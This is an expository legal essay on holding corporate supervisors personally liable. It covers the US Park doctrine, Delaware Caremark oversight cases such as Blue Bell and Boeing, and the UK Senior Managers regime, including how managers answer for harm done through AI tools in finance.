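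In December 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards and acquitted him of the other charges, which included securities fraud. The judge had told the jurors that willfulness could include reckless disregard for whether a violation would follow, and the Fourth Circuit approved that instruction on appeal. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), the same court found that the government had improperly withheld documents from him, but it left the conviction in place because the documents would probably not have changed the verdict.

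Blankenship's case was about his own decisions. The Salomon executives' case would also have been about their own decisions if they had told Mozer to enter false bids. Blankenship received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the most the law allowed. Congress had set the same one-year maximum for a mine operator who willfully breaks safety rules as for a food executive who is unaware of any violation.

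### How prosecutors use the doctrine

There is no reliable count of these prosecutions, but Liskow calls them "relatively rare" and notes that federal prosecutors must consult the Justice Department in Washington before bringing one. Prison sentences are even rarer. When the Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' sentences, it cited only two earlier prison terms under the same provisions: three months for the egg seller in 1943, and nine months in 2011 for an executive who had personally taken part in decisions to run unauthorised clinical trials.

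*The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, a 2018 review by Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, found that prosecutors had largely limited themselves to people who allegedly knew of the misconduct or were involved in it. The FDA has had its own criteria for recommending cases since 2011. According to Medmarc's *FDA Prosecution under the Park Doctrine*, they include the officer's position, authority and relationship to the violation, and whether there were earlier warnings. These criteria are not binding. An officer who took every reasonable precaution is therefore unlikely to be charged, but mainly because prosecutors choose not to bring such cases. Bentivoglio and colleagues want formal safeguards instead.

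Federal policy has since moved further in the same direction. On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that describes strict liability offences as "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil penalties instead. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), also says that prosecutions for breaking regulations should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. That June, HHS announced the factors it would weigh before referring a case to prosecutors, according to Reed Smith's *HHS announces policy on criminal referrals for regulatory violations*. In May 2026 HHS (2026) sent the White House budget office the report that the order required on criminal offences in HHS regulations.

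The order may protect food and drug executives less than it seems to. Most of its detailed requirements concern regulations that carry criminal penalties, but Park and the DeCosters violated a prohibition Congress wrote into the Act itself. The order also gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court.

Recent cases against executives have mostly involved their own alleged conduct, not a failure to supervise. Magellan Diagnostics concealed a fault that made its blood tests understate lead levels in patients, potentially including tens of thousands of children. Its former chief executive, Amy Winslow, pleaded guilty to a felony in March 2025. Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, presents the case as a continued use of the *Park* doctrine. That is a stretch, because her plea rested on her knowledge of the malfunctions, and prosecutors do not need *Park* to charge an executive who knew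 about the problem. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a former chief regulatory officer of ExThera Medical with concealing patient deaths linked to an experimental blood filter, according to Cooley's *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026).

None of this has changed the law. Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025) notes that Trump issued a similar order at the end of his first term and that Biden revoked it in May 2021. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later administration could prosecute executives for violations that happen under the present policy.

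## Directors' and officers' oversight duty in Delaware

Delaware's courts hold directors and officers liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, and a weak effort is not bad faith. A jury convicted John Park over Acme's dirty warehouse, but he would probably have won if Acme's shareholders had sued him under modern Delaware law, because he had asked a senior colleague about the rodents and heard that somebody was dealing with them.

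In disputes between shareholders and company leaders, US courts generally apply the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever it does business. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are also incorporated there, so their boards owe Delaware's oversight duty.

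Directors and officers owe their duties to the company, so any claim for a breach belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether to sue, and boards seldom sue their own members. Delaware therefore lets a shareholder sue in the company's name, which is called a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company, so a customer poisoned by its products gets nothing from the suit.

### Two ways to breach the duty

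In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. In 1996 William Allen, the head of the state's Court of Chancery, went further, writing in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that directors must try to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He called a claim that they had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Employees of Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid doctors to refer patients, and the company had paid about $250 million to resolve the resulting claims. Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the case against them was weak.

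The state's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It held that directors breach the oversight duty if they do either of two things:

- They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

The directors in *Stone* had not breached their oversight duty. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines after employees broke anti-money-laundering rules, but the board had set up a compliance programme and received regular reports on it.

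It is awkward to accuse one board of both lacking an adequate reporting system and ignoring warnings, because directors who receive no proper reports can hardly ignore what is in them. The directors of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker, faced both claims in a 2025 case. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains that the judge allowed the first claim but dismissed the second, since the directors may not have understood how serious the FDA's warnings were.

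### Why these suits are hard to win

Bad faith means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) that even gross negligence, which Delaware's courts define as something close to recklessness, is not enough to show bad faith. The directors of a brokerage could therefore be far more careless than a branch manager whom the SEC can suspend for ordinary carelessness, and still owe the firm's shareholders nothing for poor oversight.

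Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most large companies have adopted such a clause, known as an exculpation clause. It can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders seeking damages have to show one or the other. The Delaware Supreme Court classed oversight failures as breaches of loyalty, which puts them outside the clause but also keeps the standard for liability high.

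Judges also distinguish between legal risk and business risk. Directors may not let the company break the law, but they have wide discretion over which business risks to take. The Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. In 2026 it dismissed another involving the financial firm B. Riley. According to Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith*, the supposed red flags in that case suggested only ordinary business risk, and the alleged fraud had taken place at a different company.

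Before an oversight claim can reach trial, the demand rule requires the shareholder either to ask the board to sue or to give specific reasons why asking would be futile. Establishing futility usually means showing that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially, because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves or are too close to someone who does.

The shareholder has to show this without the usual power to demand documents and question witnesses. He can use only public information and what he obtains under section 220, a statute that lets shareholders inspect company records. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel) reports that Zurn refused Boeing's shareholders documents that the company had already handed over in a related federal case. The Teligent case avoided the demand rule because an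 administrator appointed in the bankruptcy had sued directly (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025, *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*).

### Blue Bell and "mission critical" risk

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, makes ice cream and little else. In early 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled everything it had made, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then had to accept a rescue investment that reduced the existing shareholders' stakes.

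One of them, Jack Marchand, obtained the board's minutes and sued. Regulators had been finding problems since 2009, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about these results, but the board's minutes for 2014 contain no discussion of them. The only mention of sanitation in that year's minutes was a September report that an outside audit had gone well.

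On 13 February 2015 Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. The directors first heard about the problem after the company had begun a limited recall. In late March they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and his staff.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2018, partly because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside auditors and regular government inspections. The Supreme Court reversed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Chief Justice Leo Strine reasoned that those measures were for managers. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report on it. The directors argued that managers regularly told them about operations. Strine answered that managers at any company will mention operations at a board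 meeting, so the duty would mean nothing if that were enough.

Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company with one product. For such a risk, directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that regularly brings them relevant information, but the court does not ask whether the system worked. Strine cited with approval a case against the directors of General Motors, whose faulty cars had killed people. The shareholders lost because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board, and they argued only that it should have been better.

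The demand rule nearly ended the case as well. Marchand needed to cast doubt on the independence of directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes, and the lower court had counted seven. The deciding vote was that of W. J. Rankin, a retired finance chief. Kruse's father had hired him as an assistant in 1981, and the Kruse family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. The lower court considered Rankin independent because he had once voted against Kruse over who should chair the board, but Strine thought that deciding to sue Kruse was a much bigger step than voting against him.

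Kruse later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine. The shareholders' suit went to trial in February 2026. Marchand had died by then, and his estate had taken over the case. Bloomberg Law described the trial as the first to test the limits of oversight claims.

A company vice president testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its products in 2011, but that Kruse stopped further testing and the company sold them anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Kruse said the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports. He also described staff and production meetings twice a week and monthly board meetings with detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). Most of this concerns managers, which was the weakness Strine had identified. The absence of listeria from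 the board minutes is also harder to explain if they were detailed.

The trial ended in late March. In Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), an analyst still thought the directors were very likely to win, although their testimony had raised doubts about the company's reporting system. A ruling against them would show for the first time what evidence is enough to prove bad faith.

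### Boeing before and after

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Zurn refused to dismiss the claim. If the allegations were true, Boeing's board had neglected aircraft safety much as Blue Bell's board had neglected food safety.

Two months later the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also promised board reforms, such as having at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) ranks the settlement among the largest ever in a derivative suit.

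| | Before the crashes, as shareholders alleged | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at full board meetings | No regular discussion | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports from managers | No regular process | Regular reports on defects, staffing and records, with prompt notice of serious incidents |

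On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off the side of a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts for a rivet repair and had not put them back. Nobody on that job had experience with door plugs, and nobody recorded that the bolts had been removed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then audited Boeing and alleged 97 failures to comply with its rules.

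Shareholders sued again, using the new reports to argue that the board had seen dozens of red flags about inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, and poor records. Zurn, who had since joined the Supreme Court but was hearing this case in the Court of Chancery, dismissed it on 13 August 2026. In her view, most of the reports described general risks that managers were already working on. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) quotes her as saying that the shareholders' theory threatened to turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

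That worry is sensible, because directors would ask for fewer frank reports if every one could later count against them. The ruling is least convincing on record-keeping. Managers had told the board's committees in 2022 and 2023 that workers were not certifying manufacturing steps properly. The law requires those records, and a missing record was part of what went wrong with the door plug. Zurn answered that the company had been attentive to the problem, with training and better tracking. On that reasoning, directors can read about the same violation year after year without being liable, as long as managers keep presenting plans to fix it.

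*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues, contrasts the ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who now heads the Court of Chancery, let that claim proceed even though the directors had not ignored the warnings. They had allegedly let illegal practices continue for a year and a half while they worked out how to replace the revenue. She also accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag, even if none would alone. The two cases are fairly easy to reconcile. Regions Bank's directors allegedly chose to keep breaking the law for a while because it was profitable, whereas Boeing's directors had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

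### McDonald's and the duty of officers

David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's as global chief people officer from 2015 until the company fired him in 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had allowed a culture of sexual harassment to develop and had harassed employees himself. He asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that only directors owed the oversight duty. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster disagreed. According to Goodwin (2023), this was the first time a Delaware court had expressly said that officers owe the duty too.

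Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, gave several reasons for holding that officers owe a duty of oversight. Officers of a Delaware company already owed it the same duties as directors. Directors work part-time and depend on full-time managers for information, so no reporting system can work unless officers collect the information and pass it on. Officers are also the company's agents, and agents must tell the people they work for about things that might affect their decisions.

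Directors oversee the whole company, while an officer generally has to deal with red flags only in his own area. The head of human resources, for example, has to act on harassment complaints but does not usually have to check the accounts. Laster made an exception for credible information that the company is breaking the law, which an officer must at least report even if it falls outside his area.

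An officer who learns of a problem in his own area must do more than report it. John Meriwether of Salomon Brothers told his boss about Mozer's false bid the day after he learned of it. Under Laster's test, he would still have had to do something about Mozer, who ran a desk he supervised. The SEC reached the same conclusion, but it had to show only carelessness. A shareholder would have to show that Meriwether consciously ignored the problem, and Meriwether could answer that he was waiting for instructions.

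The case against Fairhurst was much stronger, if the allegations were true:

- Employees in several places filed coordinated complaints with the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, and then walked out in 30 cities. A second round of complaints led to a one-day strike in ten cities.
- His department ignored complaints about co-workers and executives, and employees feared retaliation if they made one.
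- He did not report the problem to the directors.
- At a company party in November 2018 he pulled an employee onto his lap, according to Quimbee's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. McDonald's imposed a financial penalty but kept him in his job. It dismissed him the next year after another incident.

Laster concluded that Fairhurst could have known about the harassment and consciously ignored it. He treated Fairhurst's own harassment of colleagues as a separate breach of loyalty. That conduct also made the oversight claim more believable, because it gave Fairhurst a motive not to look into harassment.

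The claim against the directors failed in March 2023. They knew about the complaints but had responded with outside consultants, a revised policy and new training. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* quotes Laster as writing that directors cannot guarantee success and that "what they have to do is make a good faith effort". The shareholders also objected that the board had let an executive leave on terms that treated his dismissal as without cause, but Laster regarded this as an ordinary business decision.

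The Delaware Court of Chancery then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, an order by Laster. The directors no longer faced a serious risk of liability and could decide impartially whether McDonald's should sue him. The demand rule therefore required the shareholders to ask them first, and the shareholders had never done so. As a result, the leading case on officers' oversight duty ended without any officer paying damages, and it shows how a diligent board can protect an officer who neglected his duties.

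McCormick followed Laster's approach in January 2026, in a case about the property brokerage eXp World Holdings. Its founder, Glenn Sanford, had allegedly covered up rapes and sexual assaults by leading agents and retaliated against the person who reported them. Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability* explains that McCormick also let a red-flag claim against the board proceed, because the directors had received information about the misconduct.

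### Meta and access to records

The oversight duty is strictest about leaders who deliberately let a company break the law because it is profitable. Meta's shareholders accused its leaders of roughly that. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, paid a $5 billion penalty to the Federal Trade Commission after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of its users. The shareholders alleged that Facebook's leaders had knowingly let it violate an earlier privacy agreement with the agency, and that the directors had agreed to overpay to shield the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from personal liability. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial and before Zuckerberg had testified.

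In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made oversight cases harder to prepare by amending section 220. Shareholders can now normally inspect only formal records, such as board minutes and papers given to directors. They mostly cannot obtain emails and text messages, though a court can order more in limited circumstances. Bloomberg Law calls the change a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims and to some well-known companies leaving for other states. Texas law, for example, now requires shareholders to overcome a presumption that directors acted in good faith and to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

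The amendment should matter less for a case like *Marchand*, where the plaintiff relied on what the board's minutes left out. It is a bigger obstacle for shareholders who must prove that somebody saw a warning and ignored it, since people are more likely to admit that in an email than in minutes. It may hinder claims against officers most, because much of what officers know never reaches the board. A well-advised company can also write its minutes with a future lawsuit in mind.

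### Does anyone pay?

Critics of the oversight duty have a strong case, because most claims fail before trial and those that survive usually settle. Frank Favia, a corporate lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that the duty had been "an almost entirely theoretical source of liability". Insurers commonly pay the settlements, so even a very large one may cost the directors nothing. Blue Bell had unusually thin insurance, which Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) links to its leaders' decision to go to trial. Ann Lipton, a law professor, warned that the judge in that case could uphold the duty but set the standard so high that "it has no real bite".

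Defenders of the duty reply that damages were never its main purpose. Directors dislike being sued over people's deaths and having their minutes quoted in court. A suit can also end in a large settlement without any director losing at trial. The case against directors of the drug distributor Cencora, over suspiciously large shipments of opioids, settled for $111 million. Lawyers use these cases to persuade boards to form committees, schedule reports and keep records. Larkin and colleagues, for instance, advised directors to review their monitoring even though Boeing's directors had just won.

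Boeing is the best evidence for both sides. The first lawsuit led to a specialist safety committee and far better reporting, which a fine alone might not have done. But a few years later, Boeing workers still left out four bolts, and the FAA found dozens of alleged violations. The better reporting demonstrably protected the directors from the second lawsuit. It may well have prevented other accidents too, but that is much harder to show.

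The duty therefore seems to do well at getting boards to ask for information, without doing much to hold individuals accountable for how they use it. Higher damages would make little difference while insurers pay them. The SEC's suspensions are harder to insure against because nobody else can serve one for a manager, but shareholders cannot obtain a suspension in a derivative suit.

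## Named senior managers in British finance

Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, financial firms have to tell their regulators in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. The executives at Salomon Brothers and Penson could argue afterwards about whose job it had been to supervise the wrongdoer. A British firm has usually answered that question in writing already, so the dispute is mostly about whether the named manager took reasonable steps.

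Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals with how firms treat customers and markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, deals with the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.

### Why Parliament wanted names

British taxpayers rescued several banks in the 2008 financial crisis, but regulators sanctioned hardly any of the people who had run them. The regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, already approved senior staff and could fine them, but it had to show that a particular person was at fault, and large banks made their big decisions in committees. By 2013 it had punished only one leader of HBOS, a failed mortgage and business lender. It fined Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending, £500,000 and banned him.

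The authority also lost an important case in 2012. John Pottage had taken over a wealth management business at the Swiss bank UBS in 2006, and the business turned out to have seriously weak controls. The authority wanted to fine him £100,000 for waiting until the following summer to start a full review. A tribunal cleared him because the authority had not proved that he had handled the problems unreasonably.

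A parliamentary commission on banking standards reported in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament legislated the same year, and the resulting regime began for banks in March 2016. By the end of 2019 it also covered insurers and most other financial firms.

### How the regime assigns responsibility

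The regime has four main parts for senior managers:

- **Approved functions.** The top jobs, such as chief executive or chief risk officer, are "senior management functions". Nobody may hold one permanently without a regulator's approval.
- **Statement of responsibilities.** Each senior manager has a document that lists what he or she is responsible for. The firm files it with the regulator.
- **Responsibilities map.** Banks and other large firms also keep a single document that shows how all these responsibilities fit together and who reports to whom, so that gaps are easier to spot.
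- **Conduct rules.** Nearly all staff must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and make it comply with the rules, delegate only to suitable people whose work they then oversee, and tell the regulators anything they would expect to know.

A separate certification system covers people below this level who could do serious harm, such as traders and financial advisers. Their firm, not the regulator, checks every year that they are fit for their jobs.

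Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 adds what lawyers call the duty of responsibility. The FCA can sanction a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred, and the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or end it. Section 66B gives the PRA the same power.

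This is a negligence standard, like the SEC's, but the underlying violation is the firm's own, so the regulator does not have to prove that a subordinate broke the rules. The breach can be caused by a supplier or a computer system as well as by a dishonest trader.

### The abandoned reversal of proof

The 2013 law was originally much harsher. If a firm broke a rule, the manager responsible for that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless he could convince the regulator that he had taken reasonable steps. The NCAA's 2012 rule on head coaches worked much the same way.

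In October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, the government announced it would drop this presumption. It had decided to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms, and it thought making all their managers prove their innocence would be disproportionate. Lawyers had also questioned whether the presumption was compatible with human rights law. Critics accused ministers of giving in to the banks. Parliament passed the change in 2016, so the reversed burden never took effect.

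Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said the change was one of process and made little difference to the substance. He was right that the standard of conduct stayed the same. But Pottage won because the regulator could not prove its case, and a manager in his position would have been much more likely to lose if the burden of proof had been on him.

### Carlos Abarca and TSB

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. Its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Carlos Abarca, who had run Sabadell's Spanish technology subsidiary, became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) explains that his statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with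 SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiaries that were building the new platform with many subcontractors.

TSB planned to switch in November 2017. In September it postponed the move, partly at Abarca's urging, and publicly announced a new target of early 2018 almost a month before finishing the new plan. The project soon fell behind again. The few services TSB had moved early had all run into problems, but Abarca did not make sure the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

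On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and the subcontractors had attached caveats to the assurances SABIS was relying on. Parts of the letter described what SABIS expected to happen rather than work it had completed. Abarca wrote a memo recommending the switch, with a single paragraph stating that TSB could rely on SABIS's confirmation. He had not checked whether SABIS had tested its subcontractors' assurances, and the board's papers did not include the letter.

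TSB made the switch over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that some customers waited more than six months for normal service and that TSB paid £32.7 million in redress. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling.

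The PRA accepted that Abarca and TSB had always believed they would not switch until the bank was ready. Abarca's fault was relying too heavily on assurances from the supplier, SABIS, much as John Park relied on his colleagues at Acme. He could have asked SABIS how it had checked the subcontractors' claims, and he could have told the board about the caveats. The case against him is fairly strong because he had already seen the early services go wrong.

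The law firm Macfarlanes reads the case more narrowly. Its *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the PRA criticised Abarca directly for the assurance he gave the board, and that it remained to be seen whether a senior manager would answer for misconduct by subordinates. That fairly describes part of the case, but the PRA also faulted him for not ensuring that TSB supervised SABIS properly, which is close to failure to supervise, although SABIS was a supplier rather than an employee.

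### The record so far

Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes Abarca's fine as the first for breaking one of the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers. The fine came seven years after the regime began, and the PRA based it on the conduct rule rather than the duty of responsibility. Neither regulator appears to have sanctioned anyone under that duty, although it was meant to be central to the regime.

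The best-known cases against senior managers mostly concern what they did themselves:

| Manager | Year | Conduct | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | 2018 | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower | £642,430 fine |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | 2023 | Did not oversee a supplier properly | £81,620 fine |
| Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments firm Wise | 2024 | Did not tell the FCA about a tax penalty | £350,000 fine |
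| Jes Staley, by then no longer at Barclays | 2025 | Let Barclays mislead the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein | Ban and a fine of about £1.1 million, after a tribunal ruling |

Staley's first case is sometimes cited, correctly, as proof that the regime can reach the top of a large bank, but it had nothing to do with supervision. In 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit and Staley's part in hiring him. Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written it. The regulators found that he had a conflict of interest and should have kept out of the matter. They fined him for not acting with due skill, care and diligence, but he kept his job.

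Investigations are much more common than sanctions. In April 2022, 47 investigations into senior managers were open, according to FCA freedom of information figures cited by Macfarlanes. Macfarlanes expected more fines within two years, but few followed.

Parliament also created a crime for which a senior manager of a bank can go to prison for up to seven years if his decision causes the bank to fail. Prosecutors have to prove that he knew of the risk, that his conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in his position, and that the decision caused the failure. They do not appear to have charged anyone. The offence applies only if a bank collapses, and a jury must then be sure that one decision, probably taken by a committee during a market panic, was the cause.

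### Harm done through AI

The regime has no separate function for AI. A few years ago the FCA and PRA asked firms whether the regime should include a specific AI responsibility, and most of the feedback was against it (Noon, 2026, *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*). The regulators instead confirmed that whoever is responsible for a business area is also responsible for the AI in it. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the head of retail lending has to take reasonable steps to oversee it.

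This has a clear advantage over appointing a head of AI, who would have no authority over lending and might become a convenient person to blame. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that a business manager could avoid responsibility by blaming the executives in charge of technology or risk. But it also lists several people who might share responsibility for one failure, including the manager who approved the tool, the manager who ran it afterwards and engineers at an outside supplier. If a bank uses a general-purpose model in every department, responsibility could again be spread as thinly as it was before 2008. A careful responsibilities map would help, but only if firms update it when they adopt new tools.

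MPs on the House of Commons Treasury Committee thought the regulators were leaving too much unclear. Their report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, called for practical guidance by the end of the year on how senior managers would be held accountable for harm caused through AI. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the MPs also wanted the FCA to explain how well managers need to understand the systems they oversee. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that fear of personal liability might be discouraging firms from using AI.

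The law firm Addleshaw Goddard uses a hypothetical case to show how hard it can be to decide whether a senior manager is personally to blame. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, although advisers have warned him that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can fully prevent this. Customers now get a decision in two days instead of a month. In 95% of cases the decision is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that he is not personally to blame for approving the tool, but it considers the point arguable.

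The manager probably did nothing wrong by approving the tool, if the pilot was a fair test. His conduct afterwards is harder to judge, because section 66A covers steps to stop a breach from continuing as well as from occurring, and he had been told to expect failures. He should be safe if he had staff check a sample of decisions every week and suspended the tool when the failures appeared. The good pilot would not help him much if he waited for complaints to accumulate.

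Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, reviewed the longer-term effects of AI on retail finance for the FCA's board. His report, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026, found that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). But according to the trade publication Health & Protection, Mills also said that the framework assumed people would make and approve decisions, with "clear lines of accountability to named individuals", and that AI changes this. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the regime itself to stay the same, with some clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

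The FCA published its guidance on 19 October, within the committee's deadline. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms and from their trials of AI tools. Governance and accountability are one of the guidance's three main subjects, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. Abarca made the same kind of mistake, and a bank that buys AI from an outside developer may be even less able to check the developer's assurances.

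David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thinks the guidance does little to explain what the regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Examples give managers less certainty than a rule would, but they may matter in a future case, because a manager whose firm did what the FCA had publicly described as poor practice would struggle to argue that he had taken reasonable steps.

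On 24 November the FCA confirmed that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain accountable when the firm uses AI agents that can move money or arrange loans for customers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). This includes agents bought from another company. Technology companies must also determine whether their own products now carry out activities that need authorisation, such as giving regulated financial advice. A developer that needed authorisation under the 2000 Act would normally have to name its own senior managers. If it didn't need authorisation, the regime would cover senior managers at the bank using the agent but not the developer's executives.

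### Paperwork and few cases

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individuals accountable, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. The first changes were modest and mostly took effect on 24 April 2026. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists adjustments to criminal record checks, references, responsibilities maps and the rule that lets someone stand in for an absent senior manager for 12 weeks without approval.

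The regulators went further in the second phase, proposing on 22 October to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA estimates would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA also wants firms to notify it of appointments to some senior roles instead of seeking approval first. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could get through.

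These figures support the complaint that the regime produces a lot of paperwork for very few cases. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* reports that firms consider the regime broadly effective but find approvals, certification and routine administration too burdensome. Their view that it is effective deserves some caution, since firms have no reason to complain that regulators punish too few of their executives.

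Defenders can reply that the aim was to make managers more careful, which a count of fines cannot measure. The statements of responsibilities, unlike the yearly certificates, also help regulators prove who was responsible for what. The PRA could use a document filed in advance to show that the TSB migration was Abarca's job, whereas the SEC's staff failed to hold Penson's chief executive to a chart that his own employees disowned. The statements are therefore worth keeping, and most of the savings in the October proposals come from the certification of more junior staff.

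The lack of cases is a more serious criticism. Parliament identified two obstacles to punishing bankers: regulators could not tell who was responsible, and they could not prove that the person had acted unreasonably. The regime largely removed the first obstacle. The reversed burden of proof was meant to remove the second, but the government dropped it, so regulators still had to prove much the same thing they had failed to prove in Pottage's case.

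## Whether personal liability for supervisors is fair and effective

British regulators have sanctioned very few senior managers, but that is a failing only if sanctioning them does some good. The case for making supervisors personally liable has four premises:

1. Leaders can prevent violations by their staff more cheaply than outsiders can.
2. Penalties on the firm do not reach its leaders.
3. Personal penalties change what leaders do.
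4. It is fair to sanction an omission by someone who accepted power over the wrongdoer.

### Prevention from inside the firm

Allan Boomer could probably have caught his chief operating officer's thefts by reading the card statements, while the SEC would have had to read the statements of every small investment adviser in the country. Leaders also have powers that regulators lack or can use only slowly. For example, they can cut a broker's pay or take an account away from him the same afternoon.

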